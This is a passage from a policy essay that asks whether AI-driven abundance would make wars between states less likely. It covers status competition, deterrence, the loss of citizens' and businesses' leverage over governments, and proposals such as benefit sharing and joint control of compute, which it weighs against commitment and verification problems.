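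Relative power is the most important positional good for states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states seek to preserve it even if they don't want to dominate others, because no central authority will protect them from sudden threats. The paper expects automated labor to become a source of economic strength and AI a means of military domination. A government that held this view could welcome AI wealth and still fear a rival that gained more of it.

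Past growth offers little evidence that abundance would make people care less about status. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would become much richer and care less about how they compared with others. According to an article from the Norwegian business school BI (2026), people in Western countries are now even richer than he expected, but status has come to matter more. The article also reports that extra consumption does little for quality of life once people have met their basic needs, which supports the idea that material wants are limited. The two findings are compatible, since people who have enough food and space may turn their attention to status.

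Defenders of the abundance argument can answer that scarcity rarely causes war. In economics, a good is scarce if it has a positive price, and *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* predicts that scarcity in that sense will last forever. People compete for scarce houses and paintings every day by bidding for them. Tyssedal's argument refutes the claim that AI will leave people nothing to fight over, but not the weaker claim that countries will fight less when food, water and energy are cheap. He also writes mainly about conflicts within societies, which have courts and police to settle them.

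Security is not always positional either. France has long kept a few hundred nuclear warheads while Russia has thousands, because a few hundred are enough to deter an attack. As long as AI leaves such deterrents intact, a state can have enough power without having the most, and it can watch a rival grow richer without panic. But if AI makes them unreliable, every gain by one side threatens the other. The argument that states' wants can be satisfied therefore depends on military technology as well as wealth.

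Abundance could also include many non-rival goods, which everyone can use at once, such as a vaccine design or a method for making cheap batteries. But their owners can still withhold them. Leicht writes that the Trump administration used its export control powers in 2026 to cut off global access to Claude Fable 5, then a leading Anthropic model, in a dispute over cybersecurity.

Goods that each person must have separately are harder to make abundant. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), falling production costs are not enough, because the limiting resource must also exceed what people want. Companies with market power can keep prices well above cost. Average consumption can also be very high while a few owners control access. Similarly, most of the world could be better off than today but depend on suppliers in one or two states.

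### Who could still stop a war

Kant expected citizens to refuse wars whose burdens would fall on them, and in 1911 German financiers pressed their government to calm the Moroccan crisis. Both restraints depend on governments needing the people who object. The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series, argues that citizens have bargaining power today because leaders cannot have an economy or a military without them. It predicts that capital, resources and control over AI will become far more important than people.

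Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies this argument to military power. Owners of capital have always needed workers, and rulers have needed large populations to produce weapons and fill armies. With capable AI and robots, Carvalho writes, a country's military power would no longer depend on its population. A government that builds robot soldiers would not face the shortage of recruits that Britain had before 1914. Critch and Tsimerman imagine governments promoting drone warfare because it saves lives and money. Those savings would also make wars easier to start.

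Business opposition to war might weaken too. Carvalho expects security concerns to make the leading AI companies partners of the state and absorb them into its security apparatus. Executives whose main customer is the military would have less reason to oppose a confrontation than financiers with money abroad. Carvalho presents all this as an extreme and unlikely outcome, and it requires machines to replace people almost completely.

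Some of the old restraints may well survive. Americans who lost their jobs to AI would still have votes, and Leicht notes that their government could tax AI companies, take them over or shut development down. He also finds the economic evidence on mass job losses evenly divided. Forethought's account of competition for foreign customers implies that AI companies selling worldwide would lose heavily if a war closed their markets. A company that had built robot factories in China would have even more to lose.

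These groups' restraint on governments was also limited in the past. Germany's Social Democrats, the largest workers' party in Europe, voted to fund the war in August 1914, and the City of London's fear of ruin did not keep Britain out. If AI weakens the influence of workers and investors, it will weaken a restraint that failed in the most important case. The loss would matter more in smaller crises like the one in 1911.

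### Creating dependence on purpose

If AI erodes the dependence that trade creates between countries, governments could try to create some deliberately, as France and West Germany did with coal and steel. One proposal is benefit sharing, in which the countries that lead in AI promise others a share of the income, models or computing power. Another is joint control of compute, in which rivals would run the largest data centers together and neither could use them without the other's consent. The Substack essay *eight billion geniuses* predicts that shared computing and joint research will deepen the economic interdependence that promotes peace, but this assumes that states would agree to share.

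Benefit sharing has a commitment problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI and robots could provide thousands of assistants per person. That would leave plenty to share, but the leading country would still have to keep its promise to share it.

Suppose the United States promised China 200 out of a future income of 1,000 in return for calm during the AI race. Once the United States was far ahead, it would save 200 by breaking the promise. If China could do only 50 worth of damage in response, China would have no reason to believe the promise today.

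The promise would be easier to believe if the United States handed something over in advance, but any government that does this risks losing its lead. Washington could let China buy advanced chips and keep them on Chinese soil, where they would be hard to take back. But China could use those chips to catch up, which the American officials who designed the export controls wanted to prevent. Sharing income is safer than sharing computing power because it adds less directly to a rival's AI capability, but income is easier to cut off later, so a promise to share it is harder to rely on.

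Joint control would avoid some of this difficulty, because neither side would have to trust the other to pay later. But each would have to know that the other had no secret data centers. The Coal and Steel Community could collect production figures for steel, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Inspectors could count chips more easily than measure what the chips can do. Rendall and colleagues also think AGI could help monitor arms agreements and allow countries to make binding commitments, but governments would need the agreement before they had machines they trusted to do this.

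The shared data centers would also have to be hard to replace. If either country could build its own within six months, joint control would restrain it for only about that long. Both governments would therefore have to stop trying to replace each other's chips and minerals, which they began doing because they feared being cut off. Joint control would also give each government a new way to halt the other's work, by withholding consent. France and West Germany accepted similar risks under American protection, but no stronger power could reassure the United States and China.

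Forethought gives one reason why countries might accept such limits anyway. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might prefer a rule that stops anyone from outgrowing the rest. The argument should appeal to a middle power inside an American or Chinese bloc, because that country could be among the next left out. It is weaker for the United States or China, because a national government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.
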